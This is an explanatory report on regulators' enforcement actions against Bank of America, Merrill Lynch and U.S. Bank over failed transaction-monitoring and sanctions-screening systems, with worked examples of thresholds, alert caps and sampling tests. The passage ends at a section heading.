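# Enforcement actions over failed automated compliance systems, and what they show about overseeing AI

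## How automated compliance systems work and how regulators enforce against them

Banks, brokers and cryptocurrency firms use automated compliance systems to look for crime and market abuse in their own business. A large bank handles far more payments than its staff could read, so software screens them first and passes a small share to human investigators. The law requires firms to detect and report certain activity, and regulators penalise those whose systems fail to do so. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States. Regulators publish their findings in such cases, and these often describe a detection system that stopped doing part of its job but kept running under human supervision, sometimes for years. The findings are therefore relevant beyond banking, as evidence of how well institutions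 oversee automated systems, including AI, whose errors are hard to see.

### Four kinds of system and the duties behind them

Transaction monitoring is software that checks customers' payments for patterns suggesting money laundering or other crime. In the United States, the duty behind it goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), the act is meant to make financial institutions keep records and file reports, chiefly on cash transactions and suspicious activity. A bank must also run an anti-money-laundering programme. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the act, lists the parts of that programme in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America: internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff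 training, and continuing due diligence on customers, which includes monitoring for suspicious transactions. The list does not prescribe particular software, but large banks buy or build it because they could hardly meet the duty otherwise.

Trade surveillance software checks orders and trades for signs of market abuse, such as insider dealing or spoofing (moving the price with orders one plans to cancel). In the European Union and Britain, the Market Abuse Regulation requires firms that arrange or execute trades to have systems for detecting and reporting suspicious orders. American brokers have a more general duty to supervise their business, and must also follow anti-money-laundering law. In March 2026, FinCEN imposed a penalty of $80 million, the largest ever on a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act, on the broker Canaccord Genuity. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money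 Laundering in 2026* (2026) reports FinCEN's reasoning that Canaccord, as a market maker, was well placed to notice red flags in the securities it traded.

Sanctions screening automatically compares customers and payments with lists of sanctioned people, firms and places. US sanctions forbid the dealing itself, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose civil penalties even on a bank that did not know whom it was dealing with. Banks screen mostly to avoid violations, though a supervisor can explicitly require it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, did so in its *Consent Order* (2024) with Bank of America, which requires effective screening systems and periodic independent validation of them. In a much earlier settlement, OFAC found that the same bank had failed for more than two years to adequately address a deficiency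 it had identified in one of its screening tools.

KYC, short for "know your customer", covers the checks a firm uses to establish who a customer is and what the account is for. US banks must understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, build a risk profile from it and keep the information current. For business accounts, they must also find out who owns the company. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a pending proposal to change the ownership requirement, including how often banks must collect the information. Transaction monitoring depends partly on KYC because one legal test of suspicion is whether a payment is out of character for the customer, which a bank can't judge well if its file on the customer is poor.

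### One payment, from deposit to report

*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review of detection methods, explains that US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and that launderers respond by splitting large sums into smaller ones. For example, a café owner might deposit $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,600 on Tuesday and $9,500 on Wednesday. Splitting deposits to avoid the reporting requirement is called structuring.

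The deposit first enters the bank's core system, the ledger of accounts and transactions. A data feed then copies it into the monitoring system, which cannot examine anything the feed leaves out.

The system then applies its scenarios, or detection rules. One here might be "cash deposits just under $10,000 on consecutive days". If the bank writes a scenario poorly, it can miss the pattern. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share, gives the example of a structuring filter that reacts only to daily cash above $10,000. That filter would never catch the café owner, who stays below that figure every day. With a better scenario, Wednesday's deposit completes the pattern and the system raises an alert, flagging the activity for possible human review.

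Some banks group related alerts and score each group instead of sending every alert straight to a person. Bank of America did this, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities markets regulator, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) against the bank's brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch. A system raises an alert or opens a case when a value or score is above a set threshold. A case is an alert or group of alerts that has reached an investigator. Nobody reads what falls below the threshold unless the bank arranges for someone to do so.

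The investigator compares the deposits with the café's KYC file and account history. There may be an innocent explanation. The FFIEC mentions a house sale, an inheritance and a gift as events that make an ordinary account look unusual for a while. If the investigator finds no explanation, they recommend filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), and one person or a committee makes the final decision.

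The federal regulation in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file a report when activity totals at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that someone is disguising its origin, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character, with no reasonable explanation. The café owner's three deposits total $28,500 and look like evasion. The bank has 30 calendar days after it first detects the facts to file with FinCEN, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

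The 30-day limit runs from "initial detection", which FFIEC defines as the point when an appropriate review has led the bank to judge the transaction suspicious, not when the alert appears. FFIEC asks only that the review take a reasonable time, so an alert can sit in a queue for weeks without breaking the limit. However, banks cannot fully rely on this, because the SEC applied the words "reason to suspect" to Merrill Lynch over activity that nobody had investigated.

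Each stage in the chain receives only what the previous stage passes on. If investigators get no alerts about cash deposits, they cannot tell from that alone whether customers have stopped structuring or a data feed has stopped working.

### False alarms and misses

A detection system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert about innocent activity, and a miss is criminal activity that produces no alert. False alarms lower the system's precision, which is the share of alerts that are right. Misses lower its recall, which is the share of criminal activity that it catches.

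Take a bank with 100,000 payments in a month, of which 100 are laundering. Its system raises 1,000 alerts, and 40 of them are right:

- precision = 40 / 1,000 = 4%, with 960 false alarms
- recall = 40 / 100 = 40%, with 60 misses

Suppose the bank now raises its threshold, so that the system produces only 200 alerts, 20 of them right. Precision rises to 10%, and the investigators have a fifth of the work, but recall falls to 20% and misses rise from 60 to 80. The change would look like an improvement on any report that counts only alerts and their outcomes.

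A precision of 4% is realistic. *Tide* (2026), a paper on generating test data for laundering research, reports that traditional systems often have false-positive rates above 95%, and the 2022 review cites a figure above 98%. The industry usually uses "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, whereas statisticians use it to mean the share of innocent items that trigger an alert, which is under 1% in the example. Firms that pay investigators can easily see what false alarms cost, so they are under constant pressure to reduce them.

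Precision and recall can differ widely, as an experiment in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) shows. The test data held about 1.43 million transactions, of which 1,697 were laundering. A machine-learning model set to raise very few alerts produced 72, of which 64 were correct, a precision of 89%. It missed the other 1,633 laundering transactions, so its recall was below 4%. A deliberately simple pair of rules, which flagged very large amounts and certain cross-border payments, raised about 150,000 alerts and caught 525 laundering transactions, for a precision of roughly a third of one per cent and a recall of 31%. The comparison does not settle which method is better, because the two ran at such different alert volumes. But a manager who looked only at precision would have preferred the model, even though it missed nearly all the laundering.

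The researchers could calculate recall because they used a synthetic dataset in which every laundering transaction is labeled. No bank has such a dataset. Victims of card theft complain, but money laundering has no direct victim and can go undetected for longer, according to the 2022 review. A bank's labels come from its own investigations, and they are unreliable both when they mark a transaction as suspicious and when they clear it. *AMLgentex* (2025), another paper on simulated laundering data, notes that a report to the authorities does not confirm a crime. Investigators tired of false alarms may flag a transaction out of caution, it adds, and investigators may also close a case wrongly.

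Banks can approximate precision with the SAR yield, which is the share of investigated items that lead to a SAR. Ordinary casework produces this figure but no equivalent for recall, because banks don't investigate activity that raises no alert. To estimate what its system misses, a bank has to test separately, usually through below-threshold testing, in which investigators review a sample of items that fell below the threshold. If a bank has 10,000 unread alerts, investigates 500 of them at random and files 15 SARs, it can expect about 300 SARs from all 10,000. This estimate covers only items that the system flagged and then set aside. It excludes payments that never entered the data feed or that matched no scenario.

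Banks also miss suspicious activity when they wrongly close cases, and the records of those decisions are getting less detailed. The examiners' manual advises banks to record the specific reason whenever they decide not to file a SAR. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering* reports that federal guidance from October 2025 confirms they are not required to.

### Terms for what goes wrong

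Validation is independent testing of whether a system works as intended, done before use and at intervals afterwards. It should cover the data as well as the rules. The OCC's 2024 order requires periodic checks that all the accounts and transactions meant for a monitoring system reach it.

Drift is the loss of performance that occurs when customers, products or crimes change but the system does not. For example, scenarios written for cash transactions at branches will be of little use to a bank whose customers have moved to instant transfers.

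Alert suppression means reducing the number of alerts people review, through caps, raised thresholds or automatic closure, without evidence that the discarded alerts are harmless. It is a failure because that evidence is missing. A bank that samples the discarded alerts, finds nothing suspicious and keeps sampling has tuned its system responsibly.

Vendor opacity is a firm's inability to see or test how a purchased system works. Suppliers may keep their code, data or methods private. US bank regulators still expect banks to validate these products, as they restated in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

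### Who the regulators are

In the United States, several agencies can act on the same failure. FinCEN has overall authority over the Bank Secrecy Act but leaves routinely examining banks to their supervisors. The OCC supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise many others. OFAC enforces sanctions. The SEC and the industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, oversee brokers, and the Department of Justice brings criminal cases.

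Because of this overlap, adding up the headline penalties can overstate the total. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* reported penalties of $1.2 billion from FinCEN and $750 million from the OCC in the October 2026 case. FinCEN credited the OCC's amount against its own, so the two penalties came to $1.2 billion combined, not $1.95 billion. OFAC's separate settlement was for $11.6 million.

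Elsewhere, the leading bodies are Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the central banks of Ireland and the Netherlands. In Britain, the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation handles sanctions.

None of these bodies expects a system to catch everything. The FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect and report all the illicit transactions that pass through it, and tells examiners to judge the bank's policies and processes. If a bank followed a sound procedure, examiners should not criticise it for a single decision not to file a suspicious activity report, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Penalties therefore usually rest on a finding that the process was defective rather than on one missed criminal, which makes enforcement orders useful evidence of how systems fail.

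### What an enforcement order is worth as evidence

Most of these cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which a regulator states its findings and the firm accepts penalties or duties, with or without admitting the findings. Regulators can examine a bank's records and demand documents, so an order may contain threshold values, dates and internal test results that no outside researcher could obtain. But the wording is negotiated, usually with the bank's lawyers.

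How much a firm admits when it settles varies, even for the same bank. Bank of America neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings in December 2024, and said it settled partly to avoid further legal costs. When Merrill Lynch settled with the SEC in June 2026, it admitted only that the agency had jurisdiction. In October 2026, Bank of America admitted the facts and violations set out by FinCEN. It also admitted acting willfully, which in civil enforcement of the Bank Secrecy Act requires only reckless disregard or willful blindness, not intent to break the law.

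A firm's silence after settling with the SEC is poor evidence that it agrees with the agency's allegations. From 1972, the SEC would settle only with parties that promised not to deny its allegations in public. It dropped this policy on 18 May 2026, and Troutman's *SEC Formally Rescinds ‘No Deny’ Settlement Policy* (2026) reports that the agency will not enforce existing promises.

An enforcement order is generally reliable on basic facts, such as what the threshold was, when the bank changed it, and which transactions the system left out. Both sides have the records, and a firm about to pay a large penalty has every reason to get false statements removed. Judgements of adequacy and motive are less reliable, since a firm may leave them unchallenged to finish the matter. The biggest problem is what orders omit. The SEC's order on Merrill Lynch, for example, refers to "numerous" missing SARs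 without giving a number, perhaps partly because the existence of any particular SAR is confidential by law, though that would not rule out giving a total. Better figures sometimes come later from a lookback, which is a retrospective review of the activity that a faulty system failed to examine.

The cases also come only from firms that regulators examined and chose to pursue, so they don't show how often compliance systems fail across the industry. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that FinCEN and most of the federal bank regulators proposed in April 2026 to concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, and that the Federal Reserve followed in July. If the rules take effect, small faults that a bank caught early will appear in public orders even less often.

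Some money-laundering penalties concern human decisions rather than software. At EagleBank, which reached a non-prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice in June 2026, compliance staff tried to close the accounts at issue, but senior executives repeatedly overruled them.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Most of the systems in the enforcement record ran on fixed rules and scores that people had written. Such systems were still the norm in 2026, when *BlazingAML*, a paper on faster detection methods, described financial institutions as relying primarily on rule-based techniques. In a 2025 survey of 850 members of ACAMS, a professional association for anti-money-laundering staff, only 18% had put AI or machine learning into use, Banking Exchange reported. The software company SAS, which sells such systems, ran the survey with ACAMS. The federal guidance on model risk excludes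 deterministic rule-based software from its definition of a "model" if the software has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

Anyone who reads a rule such as "cash deposits just under $10,000 on consecutive days" can work out what it will miss, but a learned model derives its criteria from past data, and its developers may be unable to state them. A bank that replaces such rules with a learned model still needs a data feed, a threshold and people to investigate the cases, and a fault in any of these could carry over to the new system almost unchanged. Conclusions about learned models drawn from a fault in the detection rule itself are much less direct, and each case needs its own argument.

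## Bank of America and Merrill Lynch: a score threshold kept after tests showed it missed reports

Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, relied on its parent's monitoring system to find the activity it had to report. In June 2026 the SEC found that the system's score threshold had excluded groups of alerts that warranted reports, and that both firms had test results showing this by April 2020 at the latest. They kept the threshold until December 2023.

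### How Event Processor chose what to investigate

Bank of America called the software Event Processor. It collected alerts from several sources, including automated monitoring systems and referrals by employees, and handled them as follows:

1. It combined alerts into groups, which the bank called "Event Groups".
2. It gave each group a numeric risk score, which could rise if related alerts arrived later.
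3. It turned every group with 20 points or more into a case for investigators.
4. It held the groups with fewer than 20 points, and nobody investigated them.
5. After 13 months, if a group had still not become a case, it "retired" the alerts that had reached that age. Any newer alerts formed a new group.

Employee referrals went into the same scoring, so a suspicion raised by a member of staff apparently did not guarantee an investigation either.

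The 13-month limit matters most for slow patterns. Suppose, as an invented example, that a customer sets off an alert every five months, and each alert adds six points to the group's score until it retires at 13 months. Three alerts bring the score to 18. When the fourth arrives, in month 15, the first has already retired, so the score is 18 again. The customer could continue for years without the alerts reaching an investigator. The SEC does not explain how the bank calculated its scores, so the real system may have treated such a customer differently.

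### What the firms' own tests showed

Bank of America and Merrill tested the threshold by regularly reviewing samples of groups that had scored below 20 and estimating their SAR yield. According to the SEC, "certain" low-scoring groups had high estimated yields throughout the period from April 2020. These yields were sometimes higher than those of groups scoring 20 or above, which investigators were already reviewing.

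When the firms finally lowered the threshold, they also ran a lookback over groups that had previously fallen short. This was necessary because by December 2023 the alerts from before about November 2022 had already retired, and a lower threshold would not have brought them back. As a result, Merrill filed "numerous" late reports on activity it had missed, which involved hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of this activity was textbook, such as cash deposits that looked structured and large transfers in round amounts. Some was in the accounts of people named in earlier suspicious activity reports, but even with that history the groups scored below 20 points.

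The word "certain" limits the SEC's finding to some identifiable kinds of group below the threshold. The SEC found that these groups deserved investigation and that the firms knew it. It does not claim that low-scoring groups were generally full of suspicious activity, and it gives no yield figures or count of groups. No rule defines a "high" yield.

### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. A bank has 8,000 groups with scores from 15 to 19, just below its threshold of 20. It fully investigates 400 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 48 are reportable.

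- estimated yield = 48 / 400 = 12%
- margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 3 percentage points
- 95% interval ≈ 9% to 15%
- reportable groups in the whole band ≈ 0.12 × 8,000 = 960

The interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from looking at 400 groups instead of all 8,000. It puts the number of reportable groups at somewhere between about 700 and 1,200. The bank has found 48 of them, and the rest will retire unread. (They will also leave no labels from which a machine-learning model could learn.)

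Suppose 3,000 groups score from 20 to 24. The bank investigates all of them and files reports on 240, a yield of 8%.

The threshold is too high by the bank's own standard. The bank evidently considers the upper band worth investigating, though only 8% of investigations there produce a report, yet it ignores the lower band, where 12% do.

The score also ranks groups badly. The groups most likely to be reportable should score highest, so the yield should fall as scores fall, but here it rises. This is unlikely to be chance, because even the bottom of the interval, 9%, is above the upper band's 8%. Lowering the threshold to 15 would bring in the missing 960, but the score would still put the wrong groups first. If the yield below 15 were also high, the bank would soon face the same problem at the new threshold.

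An average for the whole band doesn't show whether the reportable groups are concentrated in one type of activity. Suppose 100 of the 400 sampled groups involved cash deposits, and those 100 included 40 of the 48 reportable groups. The yield would then be 40% for cash groups and less than 3% for all the others. The bank could give cash alerts more points and keep the same threshold, which would cost far less than investigating 8,000 groups. The SEC's reference to "certain" groups is consistent with this kind of fault, but also with others.

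A yield measures how often investigators decide to file a report, not how often a crime occurred, so a cautious team will have a higher yield than a strict one. Low-scoring groups may also involve smaller sums or less serious conduct, which the yield doesn't reflect. A bank could therefore have a reason to investigate a band with an 8% yield before one with a 12% yield, but it would need to write that reason down and test it, and the SEC mentions no such reason.

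### Why the threshold stayed at 20

The SEC does not say why the firms waited, but cost is an obvious possible reason. In the example, covering the lower band would take 8,000 extra investigations. At half a day each, that is 4,000 working days, or about 18 people for a year. Managers would see that expense at once, but they would learn of the 960 missing reports only from a sampling analysis.

Two official findings are consistent with this explanation. In December 2024 the OCC criticised the bank in a single paragraph for its thresholds and for putting too few resources into investigations. Akiva reports the Treasury's view that the bank prioritised revenue and minimised compliance resources (*Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*). Neither finding proves that anyone kept the threshold at 20 to save on staff.

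Pressure from the OCC may explain the timing of the change. The Wealth Advisor reported that, after the 2024 order, a spokesperson said the bank had been working closely with the OCC "over the past year". That would mean the work began in about December 2023, the month the threshold changed. If the two are connected, the firms left the threshold in place for more than three years despite their own tests, then changed it soon after a supervisor became involved.

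### Whether a sample gives a firm "reason to suspect"

Brokers, like banks, must report activity that they have "reason to suspect". Nobody at Merrill had examined the groups in question, but the SEC reasoned that the sampling met this standard because it gave Merrill at least reason to suspect that certain groups scoring below 20 would lead to reports if investigated.

A firm could object that a 12% yield shows how many groups are reportable but not which ones, while the duty to report applies to particular transactions. It could also object that the SEC's reasoning penalises testing, since a firm that had never taken a sample would not have known it was missing reports. Merrill settled, so no court has considered either argument.

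The objection about particular transactions is not very persuasive, because Merrill could have identified the reportable groups by investigating them. The objection about incentives is harder to dismiss, because a firm that fears its own test results may stop testing, as U.S. Bank did with its below-threshold tests. Regulators can counter this only by treating a lack of testing as a failure in itself. The OCC's 2024 order does this for Bank of America by requiring regular testing of thresholds.

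The SEC also found that Merrill had acted "willfully". In the SEC's usage, the word means only that a firm knows what it is doing, so the SEC did not need to show that Merrill knew it was breaking a rule.

### The $25,000 floor

The SEC had already penalised Merrill twice over unfiled reports, in December 2017 and July 2023. The 2023 case also involved a threshold that was too high. For about ten years, until 2019, the parent group that handled Merrill's reporting applied a $25,000 floor to suspicious transactions for which it had identified no suspect. That floor comes from a rule for banks that covers certain suspected crimes, whereas the floor for brokers is $5,000. A suspicious $12,000 transaction at Merrill could therefore go unreported even if someone had noticed it. Merrill paid $6 million each to the SEC and FINRA.

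The two cases call for different remedies. Someone who compared the $25,000 setting with the regulation for brokers would have found the mistake in an afternoon, without any sampling. No regulation sets the score that should open a case, so a bank can find out whether 20 is too high only by investigating some of what scores below it. Until it does, nobody can know how many reports the system is missing. Bank of America and Merrill had already tested the threshold repeatedly, and they would have learned little from another round of sampling. They needed a rule that required a named person to act on a bad result or explain in writing why not.

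The penalties hardly reflect this difference. Merrill paid the SEC $6 million for copying a number from the wrong rule and $7.5 million for keeping a threshold that its own tests showed was missing reports. In the later case, though, the SEC took into account Merrill's cooperation and the reports it filed late.

In both cases Merrill relied on a programme its parent ran for the whole group, but the SEC held that Merrill remained fully responsible for its own reporting. A subsidiary in that position has to check for itself whether the group's settings suit its business and legal duties.

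### The actions of 2024 and 2026

| Date | Regulator | Subject | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | SEC and FINRA | Merrill's $25,000 reporting floor | $6 million each |
| December 2024 | OCC | Monitoring, late reports, customer checks, sanctions compliance | None |
| June 2026 | SEC | Merrill's unfiled reports on groups scoring below 20 | $7.5 million |
| October 2026 | FinCEN | Anti-money-laundering programme, checks on foreign banks' accounts, unfiled reports | $1.2 billion, with credit for the OCC's $750 million |
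| October 2026 | OCC | Anti-money-laundering programme, late reports, inaccurate sender names on wires | $750 million |
| October 2026 | OFAC | 475 apparent sanctions violations | $11.66 million |

The OCC acted first on the score threshold. In its December 2024 order, it found a "systemic failure" to ensure that the monitoring system had appropriate thresholds for opening investigations. Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024) noted that the order carried no fine, but it does require the bank to document how it sets and adjusts thresholds. After each independent validation, the board must also receive a written report on every instance in which a faulty rule, threshold or data input kept potentially suspicious activity from further review. The report must describe the bank's remedy and the tests showing that it worked. If that duty had existed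 in 2020, the directors would probably have learned of the yields below 20 from a document they could not easily ignore.

The order also required outside consultants to judge whether the bank's corrections to the system worked and to look back for unreported activity. A separate lookback covers negotiable instruments, such as cheques and money orders.

In August 2026 the bank warned investors that the matter might still end in a fine (Kline, 2026, *Bank of America's new disclosure highlights compliance risk*). The fine came on 13 October. The three penalties totaled $1.21 billion after the OCC's share was credited against FinCEN's. *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026), a news summary, counted the OCC's share twice.

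Bank of America admitted to FinCEN that it had failed to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, carry out due diligence on the accounts it held for foreign banks, and file required reports. The violations ran from at least January 2018 to July 2025, according to FinCEN. The bank reported more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions late, over $1 billion of which involved what the Treasury considers priority risks, including Chinese money-laundering networks. According to Akiva, the Treasury also found that the bank relied heavily on inquiries from law enforcement and warnings from other financial institutions, rather than its own systems, to spot suspicious activity. Such reliance is a warning sign for any detection system, because if outsiders keep reporting things the system did not flag, its recall is poor, however good its precision looks.

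The OCC's findings of October 2026 go further than those of 2024. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a summary of the agency's announcement, the bank's system did not properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. The bank knew for years that it was not escalating potentially suspicious activity to investigators, but did not correct this. Its internal auditors missed long-standing problems that examiners later found. The OCC also faulted the skills of the compliance staff, including the officer in charge of the programme.

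The OCC said that since the 2024 order, the bank had completed few of the significant steps it needed to take. More than a year after the order, it was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity. A systemic gap in monitoring had also let through possible trade-based money laundering, in which criminals move money under cover of commercial trade. The bank had lowered Event Processor's threshold in December 2023, a year before the order, but this evidently did not fix the problem. Possible causes include a score that ranked groups badly and a shortage of investigators.

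### Sanctions screening at the same bank

OFAC's settlement is by far the smallest of the October 2026 penalties, but it gives the most precise account of how individual controls failed. Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026), a summary on a specialist blog, reports that between September 2021 and April 2025 the bank handled about $14.8 million in transactions that it should have stopped.

Most of the money passed through banks that OFAC had blocked, mainly Russian ones. In 2021 Bank of America had automated the routing of cross-border payments, using a directory of intermediary banks from an outside supplier. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the directory still listed banks that had since come under sanctions. The bank's screening system examined the payments, but 403 went through. Some did so before the bank updated its filter, and analysts wrongly cleared others as false alarms.

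An automatic rule suppressed a further share of alerts, those that exactly matched the criteria of an alert an analyst had previously dismissed. This saves work when the earlier decision was right and remains right. But it also repeats any mistake an analyst makes on every later payment of the same kind, and no one sees the repeated mistakes.

A fault in the bank's customer screening system gave alerts low or medium priority even when a customer's name and date of birth both matched a sanctioned person's exactly. Three sanctioned people made 31 transactions, totaling $56,258, while their alerts waited for review. The bank corrected the fault in February 2024, six months after it was first identified.

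The watchlist itself went out of date twice. A supplier's error left recent sanctions off the list for five weeks in 2023. Bank of America noticed only in July, about a month after another US bank blocked one of the payments further along its route. In February 2025, an internal fault stopped one day's additions from loading. The bank processed 26 transactions that day for a newly sanctioned ship-management company, then ran a lookback and voluntarily disclosed them to OFAC.

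The routing problem most resembles the history of Event Processor. By March 2022 the bank had discovered the sanctioned names in its directory and knew that some payments had already reached them. It installed an automated fix in January 2023 but did only one narrow lookback. It learned the full extent of the problem only after OFAC subpoenaed information in January 2025. OFAC considered the violations non-egregious but gave no reduction for cooperation or remedial work.

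### The bank's reply

The day after the October penalties, Bank of America executive Alastair Borthwick told analysts that the bank had "completed a lot of the work" the consent order required and had invested substantially in people and technology. He said the penalties stemmed from the 2024 order and the investigation before it, and that the OCC simply needed time to finish its work. Azhar, Basil and Schroeder (2026), in *Bank of America says it has completed a lot of work*, also report that chief executive Brian Moynihan said the bank had moved 1,000 people from other units to work on the problems. The regulators did not cap the bank's growth, as the Federal Reserve had done to Wells Fargo in 2018. Bank of America's shares opened 8% lower.

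The bank's claim to have done "a lot" and the OCC's finding of "few" significant steps could both be true, if the bank completed many smaller tasks first or worked faster after the OCC had gathered its evidence. But Borthwick's account of the timing is hard to reconcile with the OCC's statement that failures to escalate continued for more than a year after the order. The bank had also been optimistic in December 2024, when its spokesperson said in the statement quoted by The Wealth Advisor that the work done so far "positions us well" to carry out the order.

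In November, Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* reported that the case had alerted some compliance officers to the danger of running monitoring technology without proper oversight or empowered investigators. "Overreliance" describes the bank's sanctions suppression rule well, but it fits Event Processor less well because that software applied a threshold set by people who also had the evidence that it was wrong.

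FinCEN's order requires a third party to work with the bank on a further lookback for suspicious transactions that went undetected. It also requires an independent review of whether the bank's monitoring, customer checks and data governance are effective.

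## U.S. Bank and Community Federal Savings Bank: alerts capped or closed automatically

From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, limited the number of alerts according to how many investigators it had. It had sampled below its threshold, as Bank of America did without changing its own threshold, but stopped testing after getting alarming results. U.S. Bank's parent, U.S. Bancorp, accepted the prosecutors' account of the facts when it settled in February 2018, so the case is unusually well documented, including what employees wrote to each other at the time.

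### A monthly quota of alerts

U.S. Bank began using a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace in 2004. The bank ran two tools on it, according to the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. One, the "Security Blanket," scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The other was a set of 22 scenarios, which the bank called "queries."

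On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of every alert above a given level of risk. The quota was 1,500 in 2004 and 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. The bank also capped alerts from the six Queries that raised the most.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes a further restriction. Once an account had triggered an alert, Queries could not generate another on it for 90 days, no matter how suspicious the new activity looked and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. The rule therefore blocked new alerts on some of the customers most worth watching. A 2013 review of only three Queries found that it had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

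Staff chose which wire transfer alerts to investigate through a process they called "triage". The bank had no written procedure for this until the OCC asked about it in 2014. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers triggered wire alerts, though some may have been counted twice. Staff reviewed fewer than 100, or under 0.2%.

The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period, and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. As early as 2005, an internal note said that staffing increasingly determined the alert limits and called this a "risk item". In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the chief compliance officer that SARs would be 47% higher that year than in 2007, and law enforcement inquiries 123% higher, while staff had grown by 15.6%. The officer described the team as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring, but received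 no reply. The officer sent a similar memo in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

### The tests and how they ended

The bank had run below-threshold tests on several Queries since at least 2007. According to the December 2009 memo, staff had investigated 47 items just outside the limits and filed SARs on 17 of them. (The memo gives 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.) In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported SAR yields of 30% to 80% for the four Queries tested over the previous year. Members of the bank's "tuning committee" wanted to lower the thresholds, but they had nobody to investigate the extra alerts.

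In April 2012 the bank ended the tests. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers found below the threshold would eventually rise above it, and investigators would review them then. The employee who supplied this argument admitted that it came from a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had risen above the threshold. The bank's main reason for ending the tests was that they kept finding reportable activity it lacked the staff to handle. A colleague who wrote the minutes omitted this reason, partly because the OCC could ask to see them.

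Validation was also a formality. The OCC called for it in 2008, and in 2010 it told the bank that the person who had done it was not independent. Even so, the manager of SearchSpace kept writing the validations himself and asking a colleague to sign to confirm having read them. He told the colleague that a proper outside review would cost at least "tens of thousands" and that "[u]ntil we are forced to go there . . . you are sufficient."

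An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, and in 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents that included monthly alert targets and test results. But bank officials did not disclose that resources determined those targets, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. In 2013 the former anti-money-laundering officer described the programme to another manager as "smoke and mirrors". The OCC discovered the practice in early 2014, when a new examiner who had previously worked at the bank found evidence of it and began asking questions.

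A lookback, mostly over six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led to 1,528 late SARs on more than $318 million in activity that the alert limits had hidden. The limits had been in place for years, so the full number of missing reports must have been considerably higher.

### The arithmetic of a cap

Suppose N items enter a queue each day and investigators can review C of them, starting with the highest scores. They review a fraction C/N of the items, and the lowest score they reach is the effective threshold, even if the bank's policy sets a different one.

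To see how the threshold moves, assume that the number of items scoring at least s is N × 2^(−s/10), so that it halves with every 10 points. Setting this equal to C gives an effective threshold of 10 × log₂(N/C). With capacity for 125 reviews a day:

| Items a day (N) | Share reviewed (C/N) | Effective threshold | Items scoring 30 or more that nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.5% | 30 | 0 |
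| 2,000 | 6.25% | 40 | 125 |
| 4,000 | 3.1% | 50 | 375 |

Each time volume doubles, the threshold rises by 10 points, though nobody has decided to raise it. At 4,000 items a day, investigators don't read 375 items that they would have read when the bank was smaller. If one in ten of those is reportable, the bank fails to file about 37 reports a day. Investigators still complete 125 reviews daily, so a manager who tracks their workload will notice no change.

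If the bank instead fixed the threshold at 30 and had no cap, a doubling of volume would produce 250 alerts a day. Half would go unread, leaving a backlog of 2,500 after 20 working days. That is also a compliance failure. ABN AMRO, which had more alerts than its staff could handle, paid €480 million in 2021, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ABN AMRO pays EUR 480 million on account of serious shortcomings* (2021). But managers can see a backlog and have to hire people or defend a higher threshold, whereas a cap hides the staff shortage that led to it.

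Replacing a cap with a threshold does not help if the bank derives the threshold from the cap. U.S. Bank did this in February 2013, after a new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the Security Blanket quota. Staff chose score thresholds that would reproduce the old figure of 500, and monthly alerts then ranged from 380 to 610. The bank kept its caps on Queries until 2014.

### The penalties, and the case against Michael LaFontaine

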